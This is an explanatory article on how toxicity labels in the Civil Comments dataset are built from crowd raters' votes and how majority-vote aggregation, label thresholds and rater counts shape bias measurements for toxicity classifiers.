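# Majority-Vote Toxicity Labels and Rare Positives in Fairness Benchmarks

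## Toxic-comment datasets and how bias is measured in them

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely an online comment is to be toxic, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. "Toxic" roughly means rude or abusive enough to spoil a discussion. News sites and social platforms use these scores to remove comments, hold them for a moderator or decide which ones a moderator sees first. Researchers have tested such classifiers for bias since about 2017. Bias here mostly means that a classifier makes more mistakes on comments that mention one group of people than on those that mention another.

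Testing a classifier for bias requires a yes-or-no toxicity label for each comment. Because people disagree about what is toxic, dataset makers ask several raters about each comment and usually label it toxic if at least half of them say it is. Few comments meet that threshold. In Civil Comments, the large public dataset behind much of this research, about 8% do, and for some groups that leaves only a few hundred toxic comments that mention them. Researchers can use only those comments to measure how well a classifier catches toxic comments about each group.

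### What the raters judged

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, supplied the datasets that much of the field built on, along with the usual definition of toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". In Civil Comments, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and the first two count as votes for toxic.

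The published definition of toxicity appears to require that a comment be both rude and likely to drive people away. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared this definition with the raters' instructions and found that the instructions required only one of the two. A crude joke that nobody would leave over is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. The second criterion also asks raters to predict what other readers will do, and those predictions are questionable. The paper cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

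### "I am a gay man"

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man." The researchers traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, while "atheist" was not overrepresented in toxic comments.

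In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so if the training comments were toxic at about the same rate, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, a rough estimate because the published percentages are rounded). A classifier that flagged every training comment containing the word would have been right more often than wrong. With so few harmless examples, training did little to teach a classifier a finer distinction.

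To measure the effect, the researchers inserted identity terms into friendly and hateful sentence templates, producing 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to even out the counts for the worst-affected terms. This reduced bias on the template sentences and barely changed performance on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than the extra data.

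Dixon and colleagues distinguished this "unintended bias" from unfairness, by which they meant harm to people. Suppose a classifier scores every comment containing "gay" too high. On a site that deletes high-scoring comments, people will struggle to discuss topics that require the word. On a site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word may appear sooner than others, which puts other commenters at a disadvantage.

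### Civil Comments

Because people don't write like templates, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used real comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for news sites that closed in December 2017 and left its public comments in an open archive. Its users had to judge the value and civility of comments before a moderator saw them, according to Coral's *Civil Comments*, a guide from Vox Media. The archived comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites, according to the catalogue page of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

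Jigsaw had crowd raters judge the toxicity of all 1,999,514 comments. The raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to. For 448,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list of identities (24 in the released data). Human readers catch references that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Models from earlier rounds of this work picked some of the 448,000 so that raters would see identities mentioned often, so the subset doesn't represent what people usually post under news articles. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw later published the individual votes of almost 9,000 raters, which lets researchers study the votes behind the final labels.

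Borkan and colleagues describe a dataset of 1.8 million comments, of which 8.00% are labelled toxic. This share, called the base rate, is higher in every identity group they list, where an identity group is the set of comments that mention a given identity. It is 13.68% for comments that mention women, 21.29% for transgender people and 28.38% for homosexuality. The number of toxic comments also varies widely: about 7,300 mention women, 3,100 mention homosexuality, 530 mention transgender people and 290 mention heterosexuality.

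Half of the template sentences were toxic by design, so toxic examples were not scarce. They are scarce among real comments, whose labels also have to come from raters' votes, whereas whoever writes a template knows whether the sentence is hateful. Borkan and colleagues acknowledged that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption does not hold in every use. They relied on the large number of ratings to reduce the problem.

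They found more bias with the new data than with the templates. They tested two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's own classifier, and both tended to score harmless comments too high when these mentioned certain groups, most of all Black, gay or Jewish people. The effect was weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asians. The problem persisted in newer models. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, trained 16 models of several designs on the dataset and found the same association between identities and toxicity in all of them.

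### Counting errors group by group

A confusion matrix counts comments by their label and the classifier's decision: toxic and flagged, toxic and missed, non-toxic and flagged, and non-toxic and passed. The numbers below are invented, but the base rates, 28% and 8%, are close to the real ones for comments that mention homosexuality and for Civil Comments as a whole.

| 1,000 comments each | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Non-toxic, flagged | Non-toxic, passed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
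|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 210 | 70 | 144 | 576 | 75% | 20% |
| Do not mention it | 60 | 20 | 46 | 874 | 75% | 5% |

The true-positive rate is the share of toxic comments (the positives) that the classifier flags, which is 210 of 280 in the first row and 60 of 80 in the second. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments (the negatives) that it flags, which is 144 of 720 and 46 of 920. A gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups, in percentage points. This classifier flags 75% of toxic comments in both rows, so the true-positive gap is zero. It flags 20% of non-toxic comments in the first row and 5% in the second, so the false-positive gap is 15 points. This resembles the "I am a gay man" problem, since a harmless comment is four times as likely to be flagged if it mentions the group. When both gaps are zero, the classifier satisfies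 equalized odds. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) lists equalized odds among the most common definitions of group fairness.

Dixon and colleagues boiled such gaps down to one number for many identity terms at once. They took the difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, ignored its sign, and added the differences up:

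Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum is zero only if every term has the overall rate. It does not show which terms fare badly, or in which direction.

Accuracy, the share of all comments that the classifier gets right, can be misleading. Ashktorab and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that where 90% of comments are non-toxic, a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate and useless. Accuracy also misleads in comparisons between groups. The same classifier would be right on 72% of the comments in the first row and 92% in the second. It treats every comment identically, so the 20-point difference comes entirely from the base rates.

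The scarcity of positives in the second row also makes its true-positive rate more sensitive to single mistakes. That rate is calculated from 80 comments, so one more mistake shifts it by 1.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points for the false-positive rate, which is calculated from 920.

### Mentioned, writing or rating

A comment can involve at least three identities: the one it mentions, the author's and the raters'. If a straight woman writes under a news article that her gay brother should be free to marry, her comment belongs to the identity group for homosexuality, although she does not. Its raters may be gay or straight, and the final label doesn't show which.

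Fairness benchmarks for toxicity classifiers usually measure only bias related to a comment's content, largely because data on authors and readers is scarce. Dixon and colleagues worked from content for this reason, and the Civil Comments archive has no user ids. A false-positive gap on this dataset therefore concerns comments about gay people or Muslims, whoever wrote them, and cannot settle whether a classifier silences gay or Muslim authors. Research on how authors write comes closer to answering that question. Hartmann and colleagues point to several studies in which classifiers flagged African-American English too often, and a comment in that dialect need not mention any identity.

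Raters' identities matter earlier, because they can change the label itself. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) studied raters who identified as members of the groups that comments were about. They argue that these raters give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen ones.

### Two thresholds, both often set at 0.5

A comment's cell in the confusion matrix depends on two thresholds. The label threshold converts the vote fraction, the share of raters who called the comment toxic, into a label. The decision threshold determines whether the classifier's score is high enough to flag the comment.

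A comment with fixed votes and a fixed classifier score can fall in any of the four cells of the confusion matrix, depending on the label threshold and the decision threshold. Suppose one of four raters called a comment toxic, giving it a vote fraction of 0.25, and the classifier scores it 0.6. With a label threshold of 0.5, the comment is labeled non-toxic, so it is a false positive at a decision threshold of 0.5 and a true negative at 0.7. Lowering the label threshold to 0.25 changes the label to toxic, and the same two decision thresholds then produce a true positive and a false negative.

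Label thresholds and decision thresholds are easy to confuse because 0.5 is a common choice for both. Duchêne and colleagues used it for their labels and again for some of their performance measures. But a classifier score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that half of the raters would object. Perspective's scores, for instance, are relative to a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, unlike real comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers applied ad hoc thresholds to these scores, such as 0.7, often without reporting them. Borkan and colleagues warned that the choice of decision threshold can drastically change how much bias a test finds, and proposed measures that do not need one. Those measures still use labels, which depend on a label threshold.

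### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's Perspective, free to use since 2017, became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped taking access requests in February and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. After the closure, researchers will be unable to rerun earlier experiments, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

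Some of the alternatives still rely on Jigsaw's work. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that instead apply a written policy supplied by the user, so the user decides what counts as toxic.

General-purpose language models are also taking over the labelling, and researchers now use Civil Comments to check them. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, 1.25 million comments from the dataset and asked it the same question the human raters had answered. Among comments that the raters' majority called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" (or a form of it, such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Part of Haiku's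 excess comes from a lower threshold, since it called 22% of all comments toxic, while the raters' majority called 7.6% toxic. The threshold does not explain all of it, however. On a smaller sample, Yue set the decision thresholds of seven language models so that each flagged exactly as many comments as the raters had, and all seven still flagged harmless comments full of "you" at least three times as often as harmless comments without it.

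This is a false-positive gap like the one in the table, but for a pronoun instead of an identity. It is also measured against the majority label, which for two thirds of these comments comes from exactly four votes.

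## From the raters' votes to one toxic label

Suppose someone writes "Only an idiot would vote for this" under an article about a new bridge. Four raters each pick a different answer: "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The usual rule for Civil Comments turns these answers into a single "toxic" label in three steps, and each step discards part of what the raters said.

### Three steps from answers to label

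The first step reduces every answer to yes or no. In the wording that Yue reproduces, a very toxic comment is "very likely" to make you leave a discussion and a toxic one is "somewhat likely" to. Both count as one vote for toxic, so the difference in degree is lost. Doubt is lost too, because "hard to say" counts against toxicity just as "not toxic" does. The bridge comment has two toxic votes out of four. If "hard to say" counted as an abstention, it would have two out of three.

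Researchers who start from the individual votes can separate toxic from non-toxic comments differently. Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, counted a rater as finding a comment toxic if the rater judged that it contained at least one of seven types of toxicity, such as threats or insults.

The second step divides the yes votes by the number of raters, which gives the bridge comment a vote fraction of 0.5. Five votes out of ten give the same fraction, although ten raters are better evidence of how people in general would react than four. The fraction also doesn't show who voted which way. Users of Civil Comments can recover most of this information from the number of raters for each comment and the individual votes. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues count 15,855,266 of these votes.

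The third step labels a comment toxic if its vote fraction is at least 0.5. The bridge comment just reaches this threshold, so it gets the same label as a comment that all four raters found very toxic. The non-toxic label likewise covers both comments that four of ten raters objected to and comments that nobody objected to. Yue found that about three quarters of the non-toxic comments had no votes for toxicity or any of its subtypes, so roughly a quarter had at least one.

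Users can undo the third step for some releases but not others. Jigsaw published the vote fraction for Civil Comments, so users can pick another threshold. For its earlier competition on Wikipedia comments, it published only a 0 or a 1, according to TensorFlow's catalogue.

### Half is not a majority

Researchers often call this rule majority voting. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) use that name in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of Civil Comments. They applied the rule twice, once to decide whether a comment is toxic and once to decide which identities it mentions, and they note that one could set both thresholds differently.

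The name "majority vote" is slightly wrong, because the threshold is "at least 0.5" and half of the votes is not a majority. This makes no difference with an odd number of raters. With five, for example, both rules require three votes. With an even number, a tie is labeled toxic. A strict majority of four raters would require three votes, and the bridge comment would then be non-toxic.

Ties could matter a lot in a dataset with so few positives. In the 1.25 million comments that Yue studied, 7.6% are toxic at a label threshold of 0.5 and 5.0% at 0.6. The 2.6% of comments between these thresholds include every tie, along with results such as four of seven and five of nine. Ties therefore make up at most 2.6% of all comments, but up to a third of those labelled toxic at 0.5. The actual share depends on how many raters each comment had.

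### Four raters or ten

Published accounts disagree on how many raters reviewed each comment. Koh and colleagues give at least 10. VentureBeat reported 3 to 10, and up to thousands for some comments. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues give "up to 10", again with exceptions, as does *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023).

In the released files, Yue found a median of four raters per comment, with 66% of comments having exactly four and fewer than one in five having ten or more. These figures cover comments in reply threads, whereas WILDS uses only comments with identity labels, which could in principle have more raters. But that is unlikely to make "at least 10" correct. The training file has about 405,000 comments with identity labels. If they are spread evenly, some 280,000 of them are in the threads Yue counted, but at most about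 227,000 comments in those threads have ten or more raters. "At least 10" may be a mistake for "up to 10".

The mean is 8.8 votes per comment (15.9 million votes over 1.8 million comments), much higher than the median, because a small fraction of comments have very many raters. Among the replies in Yue's data, about 36,000 have at least 50 raters. Jigsaw cites sampling and "strategies used to enforce rater accuracy", an explanation that Marchiori Manerba and colleagues call very vague. Perhaps Jigsaw used some comments as test questions to catch careless raters, which would explain why so many people saw them.

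The number of raters also seems to depend on the votes. Yue infers from the data that a comment first went to four raters and then to more if they disagreed. If so, most comments that split their first four raters two against two received more votes, and such ties may be rare in the final data. The inference is only approximate. When Yue simulated votes under this rule, 21% of the comments with five or six raters had exactly one toxic vote, compared with 70% in the real data.

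### What four votes can establish

Call the set of people from whom a comment's raters are drawn the rater pool. Suppose that 30% of the pool would call the bridge comment toxic, and that its raters are a random sample. The number of toxic votes then follows a binomial distribution. If a share p of the pool would vote toxic, the probability of at least m toxic votes from n raters is

Σₖ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n,

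where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With p = 0.3 and four raters, the probabilities of zero to four toxic votes are 24%, 41%, 26%, 8% and 1%. The half-or-more rule accepts the last three outcomes, so the comment has a 35% chance of a toxic label. Under a strict majority the chance is 8%. The two rules differ only when the votes are tied, which happens 26% of the time.

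| Share of the pool that would vote toxic | At least 1 of 4 | At least 2 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 | All 4 | At least 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 8% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 31% | 6% | 62% |
| 70% | 99% | 92% | 65% | 24% | 95% |

With ten raters and the half-or-more rule, the chance that the 30% comment is labeled toxic falls to 15%. Adding raters does not always lower this chance, which is 22% with three raters, 35% with four and 16% with five, because only an even number of raters can tie and the rule counts ties as toxic. Counting ties as toxic also lowers the effective threshold below 50%. A comment is more likely than not to be labeled toxic once about 39% of the pool objects to it with four raters, or about 45% with ten. Someone who reads the label as "at least half of people find this toxic" will be wrong about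 many comments that fall between the effective threshold and 50%.

These figures assume a fixed number of raters. If rating instead stops at four when the raters all agree and otherwise continues to ten, the 30% comment has a 15% chance of a toxic label, almost the same as with ten raters from the start. If Yue's guess about the procedure is right, the 35% figure overstates the role of chance in labeling many real comments. Yue also estimated that with infinitely many raters, 6.5% of comments would be labeled toxic instead of 7.6%, but the model behind this estimate reproduces the real votes only roughly.

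Small numbers of raters also make the label threshold coarse. Four raters can produce only the fractions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so every threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 requires at least two toxic votes. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore changes no labels for comments with four raters. Yet in Yue's data it raises the share of comments labeled toxic from 7.6% to 14.3%. All of the newly toxic comments must come from the third that did not have exactly four raters. If disagreement brought in extra raters, that is where one would expect to find the disputed comments.

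### Other ways to combine the votes

The simplest alternatives to the half-or-more rule keep the yes-or-no votes and change how many a comment needs to be labeled toxic. Under an any-vote rule, one toxic vote is enough. This makes sense if raters rarely object without cause and often overlook real abuse, or if missing a toxic comment is much worse than flagging a harmless one. But the label then depends heavily on the number of raters. The 30% comment has a 76% chance of a toxic label with four raters and 97% with ten.

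Requiring unanimity has the opposite problem. The same comment gets a toxic label 0.8% of the time with four raters and practically never with ten. Under this rule, a single dissent counts as good evidence that the raters who called the comment toxic were wrong, and toxic comments become even scarcer. Some researchers require near-unanimity for only one of the two labels. For one of the experiments in which Yue replaced "you" with "they", Yue counted comments as harmless if fewer than 20% of raters had called them toxic. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the comments that raters disagree about, so an error rate measured on such a sample applies to the easy cases.

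A strict-majority rule sits between these extremes and differs from a half-or-more rule only in ties, which it labels non-toxic and the half-or-more rule labels toxic. The votes alone don't determine how to label a tie, and the better rule depends on what the label is for.

*Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used a less familiar rule on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, each with roughly ten raters. The scale ran from "very toxic" to "very healthy", with "neither" in the middle. A comment was toxic if at least three raters chose one of the two toxic answers and they outnumbered those who chose one of the two healthy answers. "Neither" counts as an abstention under this rule, so a comment with three toxic votes, two healthy votes and five "neither" votes is toxic with a vote fraction of only 0.3. On Civil Comments, where uncertain answers count against toxicity, a comment with the same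 fraction would be non-toxic.

Another approach keeps the degrees of toxicity in the raters' answers by giving each answer a number, averaging the numbers and applying a cutoff to the average. *Modeling subjectivity* describes a dataset of 25,500 Civil Comments that three groups of raters rated again. The dataset codes "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. On that scale the bridge comment averages −0.5, which is toxic if the cutoff is 0 and non-toxic if it is −1.

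Averaging assumes that the steps between answers are equally large, and this can affect which comment looks more toxic. If one comment gets one "very toxic", two "unsure" and one "not toxic", and another gets two "toxic" and two "not toxic", the first looks more toxic by average (−0.25 against 0), but the second looks more toxic by vote fraction (0.5 against 0.25). An averaged scale lets one strongly offended rater outweigh two mildly offended ones. Data on the votes can't settle whether it should, because that depends on what counts as toxic.

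Finally, a dataset maker can send disputed comments to an expert, who decides the label. This adjudication works well when raters disagree because they were careless or misunderstood the instructions, since a trained person can recognise these mistakes. It is expensive, though, and it assumes that the expert can judge the right answer better than the raters could. For a comment that some readers find insulting and others find funny, the expert may just be one more reader whose opinion decides the label.

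### Weighting raters by their reliability

The voting rules above all treat raters as interchangeable. According to VentureBeat, Jigsaw thought that weighting raters by expertise or background could make models more accurate, but left this to future work. The classic weighting method needs only the raters' votes. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who disagreed about which patients were fit for surgery.

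The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every comment has a true label that nobody observes. Each rater j has two fixed rates: aⱼ, the probability of voting toxic when the comment really is toxic, and bⱼ, the probability of voting toxic when it is not. Given the true label, raters vote independently of one another. If one knew the true labels, estimating the rates would be easy, and if one knew the rates, so would estimating the labels. The method alternates between the two:

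1. For each comment i, start with a guess qᵢ at the probability that it is truly toxic. The vote fraction will do.
2. Estimate the base rate π as the average of all qᵢ. For each rater, estimate aⱼ by adding up qᵢ over the comments that the rater called toxic and dividing by the sum of qᵢ over all comments that the rater judged. Estimate bⱼ in the same way, with 1 − qᵢ in place of qᵢ.
3. Update each qᵢ by Bayes' rule. The odds qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ) are π / (1 − π), multiplied by aⱼ / bⱼ for every rater who voted toxic and by (1 − aⱼ) / (1 − bⱼ) for every rater who did not.
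4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label a comment toxic if qᵢ is at least 0.5.

The original version allows more than two categories and estimates how often each rater mistakes each category for each of the others, so it could use all four answers directly.

In Yue's data, a randomly chosen rater flags 59.5% of the comments that the majority of the other raters calls toxic, and 6.5% of the rest. Suppose all four raters of the bridge comment have these rates, and the base rate is 7.6%. If two of them vote toxic, the probability that the comment is toxic is 56%. With one toxic vote it is 6%, and with three it is 96%. Now suppose the two raters who voted toxic flag comments more readily, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. The vote fraction is still 0.5, but the probability drops to 10%.

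That correction is sensible if the two raters are careless, but estimating the rates takes many votes from each rater. The average rater in Civil Comments cast about 1,780 votes, but the figures in Marchiori Manerba and colleagues imply that 865 raters judged fewer than ten comments each. At a base rate of 7.6%, nine comments include fewer than one toxic comment on average, which is too few to estimate a.

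A bigger difficulty is that Dawid-Skene cannot distinguish a bad rater from one who disagrees with the majority. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues measured how well each rater matched the aggregated labels for each identity, then grouped raters with similar results. One cluster, 1,044 of the 8,034 raters with at least ten comments, matched the labels poorly for every identity. Dawid-Skene would probably give many of these raters little weight. Some may have clicked at random, and others may have had a consistent view of toxicity that most raters did not share. Three smaller clusters each matched the labels well overall but poorly on comments about one identity (mental disability, women or Buddhists). The analysis is preliminary and filled in missing scores with averages, but if it is right, these raters' error rates vary with the identity a comment is about. Dawid-Skene assumes one fixed pair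 of error rates per rater, which averages out that variation.

### Condorcet's argument, and what it needs

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for majority voting in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that an odd number of people vote on it independently, and that each is right with the same probability p, greater than one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68% and a majority of eleven 75%.

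Something like this does happen with toxicity ratings. If four independent raters all had the average rates from Yue's data, the half-or-more rule would flag about 81% of the toxic comments, up from 59.5% for a single rater, and about 2.3% of the other comments, down from 6.5%. The calculation slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because "toxic" here is itself defined by the majority vote of other raters. Still, it shows why dataset makers don't rely on one person's vote, since pooling raters removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

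Condorcet's result reverses when p is below one half. If each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote among three raters is right 35% of the time, and among eleven only 25%. This can happen with a coded insult that most raters don't recognise. Adding raters then makes the wrong label more likely, and the few who understand the insult appear to be mistaken.

Raters' errors can also be correlated. Whether the reply "All of them, preferably" is toxic depends on the comment before it, which Civil Comments raters did not see, and adding more raters who haven't seen it either does not help. A prejudice that the raters share has a similar effect, and voting can even amplify it.

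The hardest condition to meet is that the question has one right answer. Raters are asked whether a comment would make "you" leave a discussion, which, read literally, is a question about the rater. If one person would leave and another would stay, their different answers are both correct, so there is no error for a majority vote to cancel out.

If the right answer is defined as whatever most of the rater pool would say, a randomly chosen rater is more likely right than wrong by definition, unless the pool is evenly split. Condorcet's theorem then implies only that a large sample resembles the pool it came from. For the comment that 30% of the pool finds toxic, adding raters makes a non-toxic label more certain but doesn't make the 30% mistaken. With raters from a pool in which 60% object, the label would converge on toxic just as surely, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between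 the two pools.

Whether a majority vote makes sense depends on what the dataset maker wanted from the raters. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues cite work by Paul Röttger and colleagues that distinguishes prescriptive datasets, in which raters apply one shared standard, from descriptive ones, which record what different people think. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset makers to choose one deliberately. If raters apply a written policy, a majority vote is a reasonable way to catch their mistakes. If they report their own reactions, a two-two split accurately records their disagreement, and the half-or-more rule replaces it with a toxic label.

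## When majority voting enlarges a bias the raters share

If raters call comments about one group toxic more often than comments about another, a majority vote can widen or narrow that difference in the labels, before anyone trains a classifier. The direction depends on how often raters call comments toxic and how much they agree on which ones are toxic.

### The demographic parity gap

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, give the fullest mathematical treatment of the problem. They measure the difference between two groups of comments by the demographic parity gap:

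Δ = |P(toxic | group 1) − P(toxic | group 0)|

The gap in flag rates can describe a single rater, a majority label or a classifier. Singer and colleagues chose it because it can be computed without knowing which comments are really toxic. In Civil Comments, the gap between comments that mention homosexuality and the whole dataset is about 20 percentage points.

A gap in flag rates between groups does not prove that raters are prejudiced. Singer and colleagues construct a hypothetical rater who flags 80% of one kind of comment and 20% of another, whichever group the comment is about. The first kind makes up three quarters of the comments about group 1 and one quarter of those about group 0, so the rater flags 65% and 35% respectively, a gap of 30 points. If comments of the first kind contain insults, the gap arises because a larger share of the comments about group 1 are insulting.

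### Five independent raters

Suppose five raters each flag 40% of the comments about one group and 30% of those about another, and vote independently. A majority flags 31.7% and 16.3%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If each rater flags 10% and 5% instead, the majority flags 0.86% and 0.12%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 0.7, but the first group's rate goes from twice the second's to about seven times.

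Both results follow from a lemma in Singer and colleagues. With an odd number of raters, one vote changes the outcome only when the others split evenly. If a rater becomes slightly more likely to vote toxic, the chance of a toxic label therefore rises by that increase times the probability of an even split:

∂F/∂lᵣ = P(exactly ⌊R/2⌋ of the other raters vote toxic)

F is the probability of a toxic majority, lᵣ is the flag rate of rater r, and R is the number of raters. At a flag rate of 35%, midway between 30% and 40%, the four raters other than r split two against two 31% of the time. Each rater's 10-point difference then adds about 3 points to the gap in the labels, and five raters together add about 15. At 7.5%, the other four split evenly only 3% of the time, so majority voting removes most of the difference from the labels.

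The vote enlarges the bias because all five raters share it. If only one rater had the 10-point difference, the vote would reduce it to about 3 points.

When five independent raters share a small bias, majority voting enlarges it if their flag rates are between about 24% and 76%, and shrinks it outside that range. With four raters, the most common case in Civil Comments, a comment is labeled toxic if at least half of them flag it. One rater's vote is then decisive when exactly one of the other three has flagged the comment, and the bias grows if flag rates are between about 10% and 64%. Yue's figures imply that an average rater flags roughly 10% of comments, so the dataset as a whole is at the lower edge of this range, and groups with higher flag rates fall inside it.

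For a fairness benchmark, the ratio between two groups' toxic-label rates can matter as much as the difference. In the 10% and 5% example, 10,000 comments about each group would yield about 86 toxic labels for one and 12 for the other. The difference is only 0.7 percentage points, but 12 comments are very few for measuring a true-positive rate.

### The square-root bound

By adding up the contributions of all raters, Singer and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap in the majority label:

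Δ(majority) ≤ (0.4688 / √V) · Σᵣ Δ(rater r)

V is the sum of lᵣ(1 − lᵣ) over the raters, calculated for each group, and the smaller of the two values counts. If R similar raters each have a gap of δ, the sum on the right is Rδ, while √V grows with √R. The limit therefore grows as √R · δ, until it reaches 100 points and no longer excludes anything. In the 40% and 30% example it is 23 points, against a true gap of 15. (The proof leaves one rater out of V, which would make it 26.)

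In their conference slides, Singer and colleagues call majority voting in small crowds "a bias accumulator, not a filter". An upper limit on the gap cannot establish this, because the true gap may be far smaller. For example, with flag rates of 10% and 5%, the limit is 24 percentage points, but the true gap is 0.7.

The gap between the two groups' toxic-label rates does grow with the square root of the number of raters when their flag rates lie on either side of 50%. With flag rates of 55% and 45%, the gap rises from 10 points for one rater to 19 for five and about 69 for 101. With flag rates of 40% and 30%, it peaks at 17 points with eleven raters and falls to 14 with 25, because a majority rarely votes "toxic" in either group as the number of raters grows.

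### What a large crowd converges to

The paper's result for large crowds assumes instead that every comment has a true label, and that each rater matches it with a probability that may depend on the comment and its group, but not on whether the true label is toxic. Under these assumptions, a 2016 theorem by Gao, Lu and Zhou shows that the probability of a wrong vote is at most e^(−RK), where K depends on the raters' accuracy.

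If the majority vote is wrong on 3% of the comments in one group and 2% in the other, each group's toxic share is off by at most that much, and the gap between the two shares is off by at most 5 percentage points. When K stays above zero, these errors shrink exponentially as raters are added, so the gap in the voted labels approaches the gap in the true labels, even when the true gap is large.

For majority voting, Singer and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

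g(1 + 2ε) + 2Cb > 1

Here g is the share of good raters, who are right with a probability of at least ½ + ε, and b is the share of bad raters, who are right less than half the time but with a probability of at least C. In the worst case, the bad raters are always wrong (C = 0), and g must exceed 1/(1 + 2ε). Good raters must then make up more than 67% of all raters if they are right 75% of the time, and more than 83% if they are right 60% of the time.

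The Bayesian rule, which uses each rater's known accuracy to pick the more probable label, converges under much weaker conditions. It fails only if the raters are, or quickly become, no more informative than coin flips. A rater who is reliably wrong still helps, because the rule reverses that rater's vote.

Toxicity ratings fit these premises poorly. The accuracies must hold for practically every comment in both groups, so a coded insult that most raters miss is enough to violate this condition. Raters in Yue's data also agree with the majority far less often on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones, which the premises rule out. If the true label means what most of the rater pool would say, the gap that a large crowd converges to includes any prejudice that most of the pool shares.

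### Votes on the same comment are correlated

In the five-rater examples, every comment about a group has the same chance of a toxic vote. Real raters react to the same text, so a crude insult may get five toxic votes and a question about parking none. If raters always agreed, the majority label would equal any single vote, and a 10-point gap would stay at 10 points.

The square-root bound has the same weakness. Singer and colleagues state it for votes that are independent given a comment's features and its group, but in the proof they treat the votes as independent given the group alone.

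*Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts when moderators will disagree. In its test data, five raters judged each comment, and 29% of the individual ratings and 21% of the majority labels were toxic. If the votes had been independent and every comment had the same 29% chance of a toxic vote, only 15% of the majority labels would have been toxic. The 21% figure is consistent with a correlation of about 0.15 between two raters' votes on the same comment, if the share of people who would rate a comment toxic follows a beta distribution across comments.

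Other data suggest higher values. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* cites agreement scores of 0.25 for tweets and 0.5 for Wikipedia comments. These scores measure agreement beyond chance and are only roughly comparable to the correlation. The table shows both five-rater examples recalculated with the same beta model.

| Correlation between votes | 40% and 30% become | Gap (points) | 10% and 5% become | Gap (points) | Ratio |
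|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 31.7% and 16.3% | 15.4 | 0.9% and 0.1% | 0.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.15 | 35.4% and 22.2% | 13.2 | 3.9% and 1.5% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 36.9% and 24.6% | 12.3 | 5.6% and 2.5% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 38.9% and 28.1% | 10.8 | 8.4% and 4.1% | 4.4 | 2.1 |
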